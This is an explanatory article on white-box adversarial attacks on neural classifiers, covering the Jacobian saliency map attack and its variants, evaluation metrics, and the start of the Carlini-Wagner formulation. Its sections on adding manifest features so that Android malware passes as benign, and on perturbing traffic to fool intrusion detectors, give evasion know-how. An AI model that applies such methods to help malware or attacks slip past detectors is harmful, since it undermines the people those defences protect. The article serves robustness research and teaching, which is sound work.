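# Jacobian saliency map, Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks: how they work and when each succeeds

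## What a white-box attack does and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. In the usual demonstration, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, then mislabels it after an attacker shifts some pixel values by amounts a person may not notice. A white-box attack is a procedure for finding such a change when the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to each part of the input. Three such attacks are the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), published in 2015, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks, published in 2016, and the elastic-net attack (EAD), published in 2017. All three look for a small change that produces a wrong label, but they measure the size of the change differently.

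### The attacker

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what they can do and what they know. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a claim of robustness is often impossible to falsify without a threat model. The attacker here wants the model to give a wrong label and may change the input only slightly. They act after training has finished, so they cannot change the weights or the training data.

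Definitions of "white-box" differ slightly in what they assume the attacker knows. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) include the training data in their survey, *Adversarial Examples*. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced JSMA, assumes knowledge of only the architecture and weights. These are enough, because computing a gradient requires nothing else.

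White-box evaluations give the attacker the network's weights, which Carlini and colleagues justify by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its whole design is public. There is also a practical reason. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that someone who can only query a network can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and try the result on the original. A network that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand weaker attackers, but the reverse does not follow.

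### From features to probabilities

An image classifier takes in a list of $n$ numbers, its features. Each pixel of a grey image supplies one feature and each pixel of a colour image supplies three, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns them into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities $F(x)$ that add up to 1:

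$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Training a network means computing how its error would change with each weight. The attacker runs the same computation but keeps the weights fixed and finds the slope with respect to each input feature (together, these slopes form the gradient). Suppose the correct label's logit exceeds the target's by 0.5, and the slope of the target's logit minus the correct label's logit is 2 for the first feature, −1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. Raising the first feature by 0.2 closes the gap by about 0.4, and lowering the second by 0.1 closes it by about another 0.1, making the two logits roughly equal. A similar change to the third feature would have little effect.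 These figures are approximate because the slopes are exact only at the starting point, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

It also makes a difference whether the attacker takes the slope of the logits or of the probabilities. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t\left(\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j F_j \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

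so the slope of the target's probability carries a factor of that probability itself. If the target is the third class above, the factor is 0.042. Multiply all three logits by ten and it drops to about $10^{-13}$: the probability surface is practically flat there, while the logits still slope as before, only more steeply.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear score to explain why such small changes suffice. The score is a weighted sum of $n$ features whose weights have average size $m$. Moving every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 features, an average weight size of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, each feature adds only about 0.005, but the total is 3.9, enough to overturn a lead of 3 logits. Random noise of the same size leaves the score unchanged on average,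 because the increases and decreases cancel out. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen.

### The smallest change that works

The attacker's problem, for an input $x$, a wrong label $t$ and a change $\delta$, is this:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

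$D$ is a distance measure. The last condition keeps every feature between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image.

The condition $C(x+\delta) = t$ is hard to optimise directly because a label is a category and has no gradient to follow. A small change to the input nearly always leaves the label unchanged, until the input crosses a decision boundary and the label changes abruptly. The label therefore gives a gradient-based optimiser no information about which way the boundary lies or whether the last step brought the input closer. The boundaries also have complicated shapes, because the network stacks many non-linear layers, and no formula gives the nearest point on the far side.

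Attacks usually replace the label condition with a function that has a slope. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, added the network's loss for the target label to the distance and minimised the sum. They tried different weightings of the two terms until they got a close adversarial example. Other methods search greedily instead of seeking the exact minimum.

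Neither approach guarantees finding the smallest change. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 1.5, the nearest one is at most 1.5 away. An attack that finds nothing shows very little, since a better attack might still succeed. Carlini and Wagner describe an attack as giving an upper bound on robustness, which is too high to be useful if the attack is weak.

### Four ways to measure a change

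Researchers measure $D$ with one of four distances. L0 is the number of features that changed, L1 the sum of the absolute changes, L2 the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) and L-infinity the largest single change. Here they are for a short change vector, with a second one for comparison:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
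| (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first vector is smaller under L0 and L1, while the second is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. So an attack that minimises one distance produces a different kind of image from one that minimises another.

L0 counts the altered features regardless of how far each one moves, so minimising it favours changing only a few features, and a pixel may go from black to white. L-infinity measures only the largest change. Once one feature has moved by 0.2, all the others can move by 0.2 without increasing the total, and the result is a faint change spread over the whole image. Minimising L2 also favours spreading, since a single change of 0.4 has an L2 length of 0.4, while four changes of 0.1 have a length of only 0.2. The L1 length is 0.4 in both cases. In practice, attacks use L1 as a substitute for L0, which has no useful gradient, because minimising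 L1 tends to leave many features unchanged.

L0 distances for colour images can be misleading to compare because they depend on how changes are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour values changed, whereas JSMA counts each changed colour value separately, so the same altered image can score three times as high under JSMA's convention.

None of these distances matches human vision, and nobody in this literature really claims otherwise. Carlini and colleagues call bounding such distances "highly limited" as a model of real threats. For malware, for instance, the size of the edit hardly matters as long as the program still does its damage. They still defend the approach because a network that fails under these simplified conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

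### Which label, and how much change

A targeted attack tries to make the model predict one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and is therefore easier. An untargeted attack can run a targeted attack for each wrong label and keep the result closest to the original input, or it can lower the probability of the correct class. With only two classes, the two types of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

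Some target labels are much harder to reach than others. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that making a classifier read a 7 as a 6 was about the hardest. Papers therefore report three figures for targeted attacks: the best case (the easiest target label for each image), the average case (a label picked at random) and the worst case (the hardest label). The best case can make an attack look stronger than it is. If a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack on the other 20% of images is to change nothing. The reported worst case can also be easier than the true one. For a task with 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner saved time by trying 100 random target labels and taking the hardest of those.

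Attacks also differ in what they do about size. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attack implementations, distinguish minimum-distance attacks, which look for the smallest change that works, from fixed-budget attacks, which look for the most damaging change within a set distance $\epsilon$. The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in one step, in whichever direction raises the loss $L$ on the correct label $y$:

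$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Iterative versions repeat this with smaller steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack of this kind, takes such steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one moves the point back into the allowed set $S$ around $x$ if it has strayed outside:

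$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\right)$$

The choice of $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel may change, is partly a matter of taste. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an 8-bit image doesn't record differences finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than that. For handwritten digits they allowed 0.25, a quarter of the full range, because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank and people can still read the altered digits. With that limit, one gradient-sign step gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

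Adversarial training and defensive distillation are two defences that often come up alongside these attacks. Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues use PGD to find a damaging change for each training image, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Defensive distillation retrains a network on its own softened outputs, produced by dividing the logits by a high "temperature" $T$ before the softmax, and then uses the retrained network at temperature 1.

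### The three datasets

Nearly all the original experiments use the same three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits in ten classes, and each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 features. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, also in ten classes, with 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 features. ImageNet contains larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual target network for ImageNet is Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colour channels, or 268,203 features.

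Yuan and colleagues consider MNIST and CIFAR-10 too easy to attack and to defend, and recommend ImageNet, but MNIST is the hardest of the three to attack when measured by the average change per feature. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) ran the L2 version of the CW attack on all three. Dividing their average L1 distances by the number of features gives a change of about 0.029 per feature on MNIST, 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0009 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the networks differ as well as the images, but it fits the linear argument above that the more features an attack can change, the less it has to change each one.

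### What a success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wanted wrong label. On its own it can be close to meaningless. Take two imaginary attacks on the same four images:

| | L2 distances of the examples found | Success at any distance | Success within 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 100% | 75% |
| Attack B | 0.9, 2.0, 3.5, 6.0 | 100% | 25% |

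Carlini and Wagner count an attack as a success "no matter how much change was required". Under that rule, replacing each image with a photograph of the target class would score 100%, so their success rates need to be read alongside the distances printed next to them.

Papers usually average distances over successful attempts only, so an attack that rarely succeeds can still have a low average. In the ImageNet results of Chen and colleagues, a one-step gradient attack has an average L2 distance of 0.187, against 0.705 for CW, but it succeeded in 1% of attempts, while CW succeeded in all of them. Even when two attacks always succeed, which one makes the smaller changes can depend on the distance measure. On MNIST, CW and an iterative gradient-sign attack both reached 100% success, but CW made the smaller changes by L2 (1.97 against 3.47) and the gradient-sign attack by L-infinity (0.23 against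 0.51).

A better summary is the success rate at each budget $\epsilon$, meaning the share of images for which the attack found an adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting this rate as a full curve, since an attack or defence may behave differently at different budgets. The median distance that many minimum-distance papers report is one point on this curve, the budget at which half the attacks succeed.

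An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the budget, so a rate quoted without its budget is ambiguous. *SDM* (2026), a preprint on a newer attack, reports results for CW against a defended network on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The success rate rises from 61.63% to 99.16% as the L-infinity budget grows from 4/255 to 24/255.

Every attack should succeed with a large enough budget, so Cinà and colleagues treat a curve that levels off early as a possible sign of a fault in the attack. In the same CW results, the success rate under L2 stays at 89.03% for the two largest budgets. APGD, a fixed-budget attack, reaches 99.71% and 99.96% on the same network at those budgets, so CW missed about a tenth of the adversarial examples it could have found. The fault may even be in the code, since Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack can give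 significantly different results.

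## The Jacobian saliency map attack

JSMA makes large changes to a few features. It is a greedy algorithm. At each step it finds the features whose change would most help the attack, changes them, and repeats the process from the new image. It measures the perturbation by L0, which counts the changed features and ignores the size of each change, and Papernot and colleagues turned each selected pixel fully white.

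### The algorithm step by step

The attack first computes the Jacobian, a table of the slope of every output with respect to every input feature. For an MNIST classifier, the table covers 784 features and 10 classes. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative because they compute it forward from the input, applying the chain rule one layer at a time. Training uses only the slope of a single error value, but the Jacobian has separate slopes for each of the ten outputs, so the attacker can see which class scores would rise and which would fall if a pixel's value increased.

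The same paper illustrates how slopes help an attacker, using a toy network whose task is to compute the logical AND of its two inputs after rounding. At (1, 0.37) its output is 0.11, and at (1, 0.43) it is 0.95. Both points round to (1, 0), for which the right answer is 0, so (1, 0.43) is an adversarial example. The slope with respect to the second input spikes in this region and is small wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker who knows the slopes can therefore find where a small change to an input will change the output greatly.

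With a classifier, the attacker wants features that raise the target's logit and lower the other logits. The saliency map gives each feature a score for doing both:

$$S(x,t)_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

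A feature scores zero if increasing it would lower the target's logit or raise the sum of the other logits. Otherwise, its score is the slope of the target's logit multiplied by the absolute value of the slope of that sum. A feature with slopes of 2 and −3 scores 6, while one with slopes of 4 and −0.5 scores 2, because increasing it lowers the other logits only slightly. Papernot and colleagues write the formula with the probabilities $F$, but they used the logits in their experiments.

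When the attack decreases features instead, the target class's slope must be negative and the sum of the other classes' slopes positive. Lowering the feature then raises the target's output and lowers the combined output of the others.

The attacker sets two parameters. Theta ($\theta$) is the amount added to each selected feature, and Upsilon ($\Upsilon$) is the largest share of features the attack may change. On MNIST the attack runs like this:

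1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of features in the search set, which at the start contains all 784.
3. Add $\theta$ to both features of the best pair.
4. Drop either feature from the search set if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the label is now the target, if the number of changes has reached $\Upsilon$, or if the search set is empty. Otherwise return to step 1.

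Each step changes two pixels, so an $\Upsilon$ of 14.5% allows 56 steps and at most 112 pixels.

With $\theta = 1$, the attack sets each selected pixel to 1 and removes it from the search set. It never changes a pixel twice or reverses a change, even if a later step makes that change unnecessary. Papernot and colleagues call this a best-first search without backtracking. The set of altered pixels can only grow, whereas CW-L0 starts with every pixel and discards the ones it doesn't need.

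### Why the attack searches pairs

Very few single pixels meet both sign conditions. The logits have no fixed total, so a pixel that raises the target's logit may well raise several others too. If the slopes for the nine other digits add up to more than zero, the attack rejects the pixel.

Papernot and colleagues get around this by scoring two pixels together, so that one can make up for a small flaw in the other. For pixels $p$ and $q$, add up the slopes:

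$$A = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_p} + \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_q}, \qquad B = \sum_{j \neq t} \left( \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_p} + \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_q} \right)$$

Among the pairs with $A > 0$ and $B < 0$, the attack picks the one with the largest score, $-A \times B$. Their own example uses two pixels that both fail alone:

| | Slope of the target | Sum of the other slopes | Result |
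|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel $p$ | 5 | 0.1 | fails: raises the other classes |
| Pixel $q$ | −0.5 | −6 | fails: lowers the target |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | passes, with a score of 26.55 |

Groups of three or more would relax the conditions further, but the number of combinations grows with the size of the group.

Even searching over pairs takes a lot of computation on large images. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per attack. For the 299 × 299 × 3 images of Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner estimate that the search takes $2^{36}$ operations per step, which counts each pair in both orders. Counting each pair once gives about 36 billion, some 117,000 times the MNIST number. The attack would also need far more steps, up to 19,444 at an $\Upsilon$ of 14.5%.

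Comparing pairs of features is the slow step in JSMA. Computing the gradients is quick, because the score needs only two slopes per feature, one for the target's logit and one for the sum of the other logits, and two backward passes through the network supply both. But the attacker can't skip the pair comparison. Carlini and Wagner report that JSMA's success "falls off dramatically" without it, so they recorded the attack as always failing on ImageNet.

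### The 2015 experiment on MNIST

The target network was a version of LeNet, a design for reading handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 filters, each followed by pooling, then a layer of 500 neurons and a ten-way softmax. It labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

Papernot and colleagues attacked one image of each digit, targeting each of the nine other labels in turn, with $\theta = 1$ and no limit on the number of changes. All 90 attacks succeeded. They also started from a completely black image and built one adversarial example for each class. A person can recognise the digit in the examples for 0, 2, 3 and 5, which suggests that the saliency map picks out pixels that matter for a class.

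The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets, with every image again aimed at nine wrong labels, for a total of 270,000 attempts. With $\theta$ still at 1 and $\Upsilon$ set to 14.5%, the attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. The successful examples differed from the originals in 4.02% of their pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Including failed attempts raises the average to 4.44%, because those reached the 14.5% limit. The success rate was almost identical on the three sets, so it made little difference whether the network had trained on the image.

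They chose the value of $\Upsilon$ after seeing that a larger one barely improved the success rate. The rate probably levels off at 97% because the greedy search sometimes gets stuck, not because the remaining images have no adversarial examples. The 4% figure understates how much the images change. Most of the pixels that can change in an MNIST image start out black, and these move by the largest amount possible, so JSMA's changes are about as large as they can be by L-infinity even though they are small by L0.

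#### Adding ink and removing it

Decreasing pixel values worked much less well. With $\theta = -1$, the attack succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, changing 3.62% of pixels in the successful examples. Papernot and colleagues argue that the success rate was lower because removing pixels removes information the network needs for any label. It may also be partly because a handwritten digit is mostly black background, so there are far fewer pixels to turn down than to turn up.

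Later results suggest that the gap depends on the test. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) tested both increasing and decreasing pixels without a cap, and kept only the easiest target label for each image. With gradients of the probabilities, decreasing pixels always succeeded on MNIST and needed slightly fewer changes than increasing them (16.9 features against 17.9). On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, decreasing also always succeeded but needed 32.3 changes, against 17.5 for increasing. So the attack can work by darkening an image, though a tight cap or a hard target label may stop it.

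#### Hard and easy pairs of digits

About 3% of the 270,000 attempts failed, and the failure rate depended on the original and target digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to disguise as other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This fits an attack that can only add white pixels, because it can push a 1 towards an 8 by adding a few strokes but can't erase the extra strokes in an 8 to make it look like a 1.

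Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during attacks and found that pairs of original and target labels differed mostly in how many changes it took to leave the original label. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of changes for all pairs. Some digits need more changes to leave their original label because the classifier starts out more confident in it.

A success rate at one value of $\Upsilon$ is a crude measure of difficulty, so they also defined a hardness score for a source digit $s$ and target $t$:

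$$H(s,t) = \int_{\tau} \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the success rate and $\varepsilon$ the average share of pixels changed at that rate. To estimate hardness, they ran the attack at nine values of $\Upsilon$ from 0.3% to 38.3%, with 9,000 adversarial examples at each. This takes a lot of computation, so they also devised a quicker predictor, which is 1 minus the share of feature pairs that score above zero in the first saliency map. The closer it is to 1, the fewer useful pairs the attack can change at the start and the harder the target should be to reach. Averaged for each pair of digits, the predictor showed much the same pattern as the hardness scores.

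They then suggested using its minimum over many images and targets to measure a whole network's robustness. That goes rather too far, because it only measures how many choices JSMA has for its first change to an image.

#### What people saw

To check that the altered images still looked like the original digits, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked participants whether an image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

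| Images shown | Recognised as a digit | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Below 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| Above 14.29% changed | not given | 71% |

The threshold of 14.29% is 112 of 784 pixels, the most that the attack can alter in its limit of 56 steps. People could therefore still read nearly all the images that the attack produced within that limit. Their accuracy also depended on $\theta$, the size of each change. They read the digits about as well as the originals when $\theta$ was between −0.7 and 0.7, and got about 90% right at −1 and 1.

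The study asked people to name the digit, so it didn't test whether they could perceive the changes, though Papernot and colleagues conclude from it that humans cannot. A 7 surrounded by thirty white specks is easy to read even though it has obviously been altered. Carlini and Wagner describe even their own L0 examples, which alter fewer pixels than JSMA's, as visually noticeable.

### Logits or probabilities

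JSMA has two versions, which Carlini and Wagner named JSMA-Z and JSMA-F. JSMA-Z uses gradients of the logits, as in the 2015 experiment, and JSMA-F uses gradients of the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues preferred the logits because the softmax produces extreme slopes, and they reported better results with the logits. They switched to the probabilities when they later attacked defensively distilled networks, but the probabilities on those networks are so flat that JSMA-F almost always fails.

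The choice changes the algorithm more than it might seem to. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if the target's probability rises, the total of the others falls by the same amount:

$$\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}$$

The two sign conditions then become one. A feature is rejected only if increasing it would lower the target's probability, and otherwise its score is the square of its slope. For a pair, $B = -A$, so the best pair is the two features with the largest slopes. JSMA-F can find them by scanning a list of features, without comparing pairs. Only JSMA-Z therefore needs the huge search on ImageNet, although Carlini and Wagner list both versions as failing there.

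JSMA-Z also treats every logit as equally important, which Carlini and Wagner point out as a weakness. Suppose increasing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the logit of the least likely class by 15. JSMA-Z will reject the pixel, even if that class is so far behind that 15 makes no difference. If the same pixel also lowers the current label's logit by 4, the target gains 14 on the current label, but JSMA-Z still rejects the pixel because the other logits rise by 11 in total.

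JSMA-F would accept it. When a network is confident in its current label $s$, the probability $F_s$ is close to 1 and the slope of the target's probability is roughly

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \approx F_t \left( \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial Z_s}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

The factor $F_t$ is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect their order. JSMA-F therefore ranks features by how fast they close the gap between the target and the current label, which has to close for the label to change. JSMA-Z's ranking depends partly on logit changes that have no effect on the label. For example, if a pixel raised all ten logits by the same amount, the probabilities wouldn't change, but $B$ would increase by nine times that amount.

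Wiyatno and Xu's measurements agree with this. They attacked networks they had retrained on the networks' own outputs at temperature 1, which gives no real protection. When increasing pixels, JSMA-F needed 17.9 changes on MNIST, 17.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 15.5 on CIFAR-10, while JSMA-Z needed 52.0, 45.1 and 42.2. Both versions always succeeded, but because of its rejections JSMA-Z needed two and a half to three times as many changes. Papernot and colleagues found the opposite, but they used a different network and give no figures for this finding. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) addresses the same weakness with the variants Weighted JSMA and Taylor JSMA. Weighted JSMA gives less influence to the gradients of improbable classes.

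### Maximal JSMA: no target and no direction

The original attack requires choosing a target label and a direction for the changes in advance, and a poor choice of either can make it need many extra changes or fail. Wiyatno and Xu modified the attack so that it needs neither choice.

The original attack is targeted. Its non-targeted version applies the saliency map in reverse to the true label, picking pixels that lower that label's score and raise the others. The attack stops as soon as the network assigns any other label.

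Maximal JSMA also drops the direction. At each step it scores every pair of pixels for every class, including the true one, and no longer insists that $A$ be positive and $B$ negative. They need only have opposite signs, which makes $-A \times B$ positive. The attack takes the highest score overall and works out the direction from the sign of $A$:

- If the winning class is a wrong label, the attack raises the two pixels when $A$ is positive and lowers them when $A$ is negative.
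- If the winning class is the true label, it does the opposite, since the aim is now to make that class less likely.

An attack that can both raise and lower pixel values might raise a pixel in one step and lower it in the next. To prevent this, Maximal JSMA records the direction in which it last changed each pixel, and removes a pixel from the search when a change reverses the previous one.

Wiyatno and Xu ran the variants on every test image that the network had labelled correctly, with full-size changes and no cap. These are the average numbers of features changed, on the networks retrained at temperature 1:

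| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-F, increasing | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| JSMA-F, decreasing | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| Maximal JSMA, probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Maximal JSMA, logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

(Readers of the paper should know that it uses "JSMA+F" and "JSMA-F" for increasing and decreasing, so its "JSMA-F" means something narrower than Carlini and Wagner's.)

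Maximal JSMA made the fewest changes on MNIST, but on the other two datasets plain JSMA-F did slightly better when it increased pixel values. This comparison favours plain JSMA because its figures use the easiest of nine target labels for each image. An attacker would have to run it nine times to find that label, while Maximal JSMA gets close in a single run. This reduces computation by less than a factor of nine, because each step of Maximal JSMA scores ten classes. The attacker mainly gains convenience, along with a version that works nearly as well on logits as on probabilities.

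In the same paper, a smaller $\theta$ made the changes fainter but spread them over more pixels, which is often preferable for images. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any pixel, Maximal JSMA on the ordinary MNIST network altered 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, but the L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. The success rate dropped slightly, from 100% to 98.2%.

### When features are all or nothing

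Some kinds of data don't allow small changes to a feature. An Android app, for example, either requests access to the camera or doesn't. An attack that spreads faint changes over thousands of features doesn't work on such data, but one that makes a few complete changes is well suited to it. Papernot and colleagues had already named malware as a domain where altering fewer features should make attacks easier.

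Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, tried this on DREBIN, a dataset of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app has 545,333 binary features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, uses certain hardware or contains a certain network address in its code. Most are 0, and a malicious app has an average of 62 features set to 1.

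The altered app must still work as malware, so they set three restrictions:

- The attack may add features but never remove them, in case the app depends on what it removes.
- It may add only entries in the app's manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. An extra entry there is one more line of text and leaves the code alone.
- It may add at most 20 features, which keeps an average app within the normal range of sizes.

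The attack is simpler than the one for images. It computes the slope of the "benign" probability for every manifest feature the app lacks, adds the feature with the largest slope, and recomputes. It stops when the network labels the app benign, when it has added 20 features, or when no remaining feature has a positive slope. It doesn't search pairs of features and doesn't need to, because using probabilities makes the two sign conditions the same. Its main difficulty is that each addition changes a feature from 0 to 1, a step large enough that the network's response may differ from what the slope predicts.

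Grosse and colleagues trained their own classifiers because they knew of no public malware detector built on a neural network. These had between one and four hidden layers and labelled roughly 93% to 99% of apps correctly. The success rate is the share of malware that a network caught before the attack and missed afterwards:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Share of malware in each training batch | Success rate | Features added on average |
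|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 84.05% | 11.5 |
| 200 | 40% | 81.89% | 11.5 |
| 200, 200 | 30% | 63.08% | 14.5 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 35.31% | 17.8 |

For most of the networks, the rate was between 55% and 80%. The paper's text gives 50% as the lowest rate, but its results include three networks below that. Networks trained on a higher share of malware tended to resist the attack better, but there were many exceptions, including the most vulnerable network in the table, which had the highest share. The number and size of layers showed no clear pattern.

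These rates are lower than the 97% on MNIST, but the attack was much more constrained. It could only add features, and at most 20 of them, which is less than 0.004% of the total. Grosse and colleagues changed lists of features and argued that the apps would still run, but they report no test of rebuilt apps.

They also tried to make the classifiers harder to fool. Reducing the number of features usually made them easier to fool, even though it leaves the attacker fewer options. When they trained a network on manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. With fewer features, each one has more influence on the label, and the attacker could add the manifest features this network relied on. Retraining on 100 adversarial apps reduced the rate from 73% to 67% on one network, but retraining on 250 raised it to 79%.

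The attack's success depends heavily on the data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) repeated the attack with a limit of 25 additions. Every attempt succeeded on the APDS dataset, with 13.57 additions on average, but only 33% succeeded on Drebin500, a DREBIN dataset. The average there was only 1.89 additions, so the attack probably ran out of features that would help before it reached the limit.

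#### Network traffic and sensor readings

Researchers have since applied JSMA to intrusion detectors for computer networks and industrial plants. The data are tables with a few dozen columns, so the pair search takes very little compute. Keeping the altered input valid is harder than with a manifest, however, because the columns depend on one another. A record can't report more packets without more bytes, and packets have to follow a protocol. A high success rate means little if the altered records describe traffic that nobody could send. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) reviews earlier JSMA attacks on intrusion detectors and finds that they handle validity poorly. One study leaves it unclear how its altered traffic stays realistic, and another builds network constraints into JSMA but is vague about how it enforces them.

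Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used JSMA to train detectors rather than to evade them. Their data come from a working water-treatment testbed in Singapore, which provides 51 sensor and actuator readings per second. They used JSMA to alter records of attacks on the plant, then added the resulting 112,480 records to 410,400 records of normal operation. Detectors trained on this mixture reached 95% accuracy on the original attack records.

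That result is weaker than it looks. About 88% of the test records are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 88%. The altered training records also came from the recordings that Mustafa and colleagues used for the test. They never trained on the originals directly, but the experiment can't show how the detectors would handle a new kind of attack.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compares eight attacks, including JSMA and CW, on detectors of malicious network traffic. Alatawi made the adversarial examples on one neural network and tried them on fifteen detection models. On average, 41% of the altered records passed as normal traffic, and an ensemble of models trained on adversarial examples cut this to 3%. Both figures are averages over all eight attacks, so the rates for JSMA could be well above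 or below them.

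## The Carlini-Wagner attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attacks adjust every feature at once over thousands of small steps, and a later step can undo an earlier one, whereas JSMA never reverses a change. There are three attacks, for L2, L0 and L-infinity distance. CW-L2 is the basic method. CW-L0 runs CW-L2 repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels, and CW-L-infinity replaces the distance term with a different penalty.

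Carlini and Wagner built the attacks to test defensive distillation, which had stopped earlier attacks almost completely. The problem of finding an adversarial example can be formulated in many ways, so Carlini and Wagner tried several and kept the one that found examples closest to the original inputs.

### Replacing the label with a number

The attacker wants the smallest change $\delta$ for which $C(x+\delta) = t$, but a label has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for a function $f$ that is zero or less when the network gives the target label and positive when it doesn't. Apart from ties, the gap between two logits does this:

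$$\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, the gap is 3. The gap reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the other logits. Each small step changes the gap slightly, even when the label stays the same.

The problem is now to minimise the distance subject to $f(x+\delta) \leq 0$. Gradient descent can't handle that kind of condition directly, so the attack adds $f$ to the distance as a penalty:

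$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

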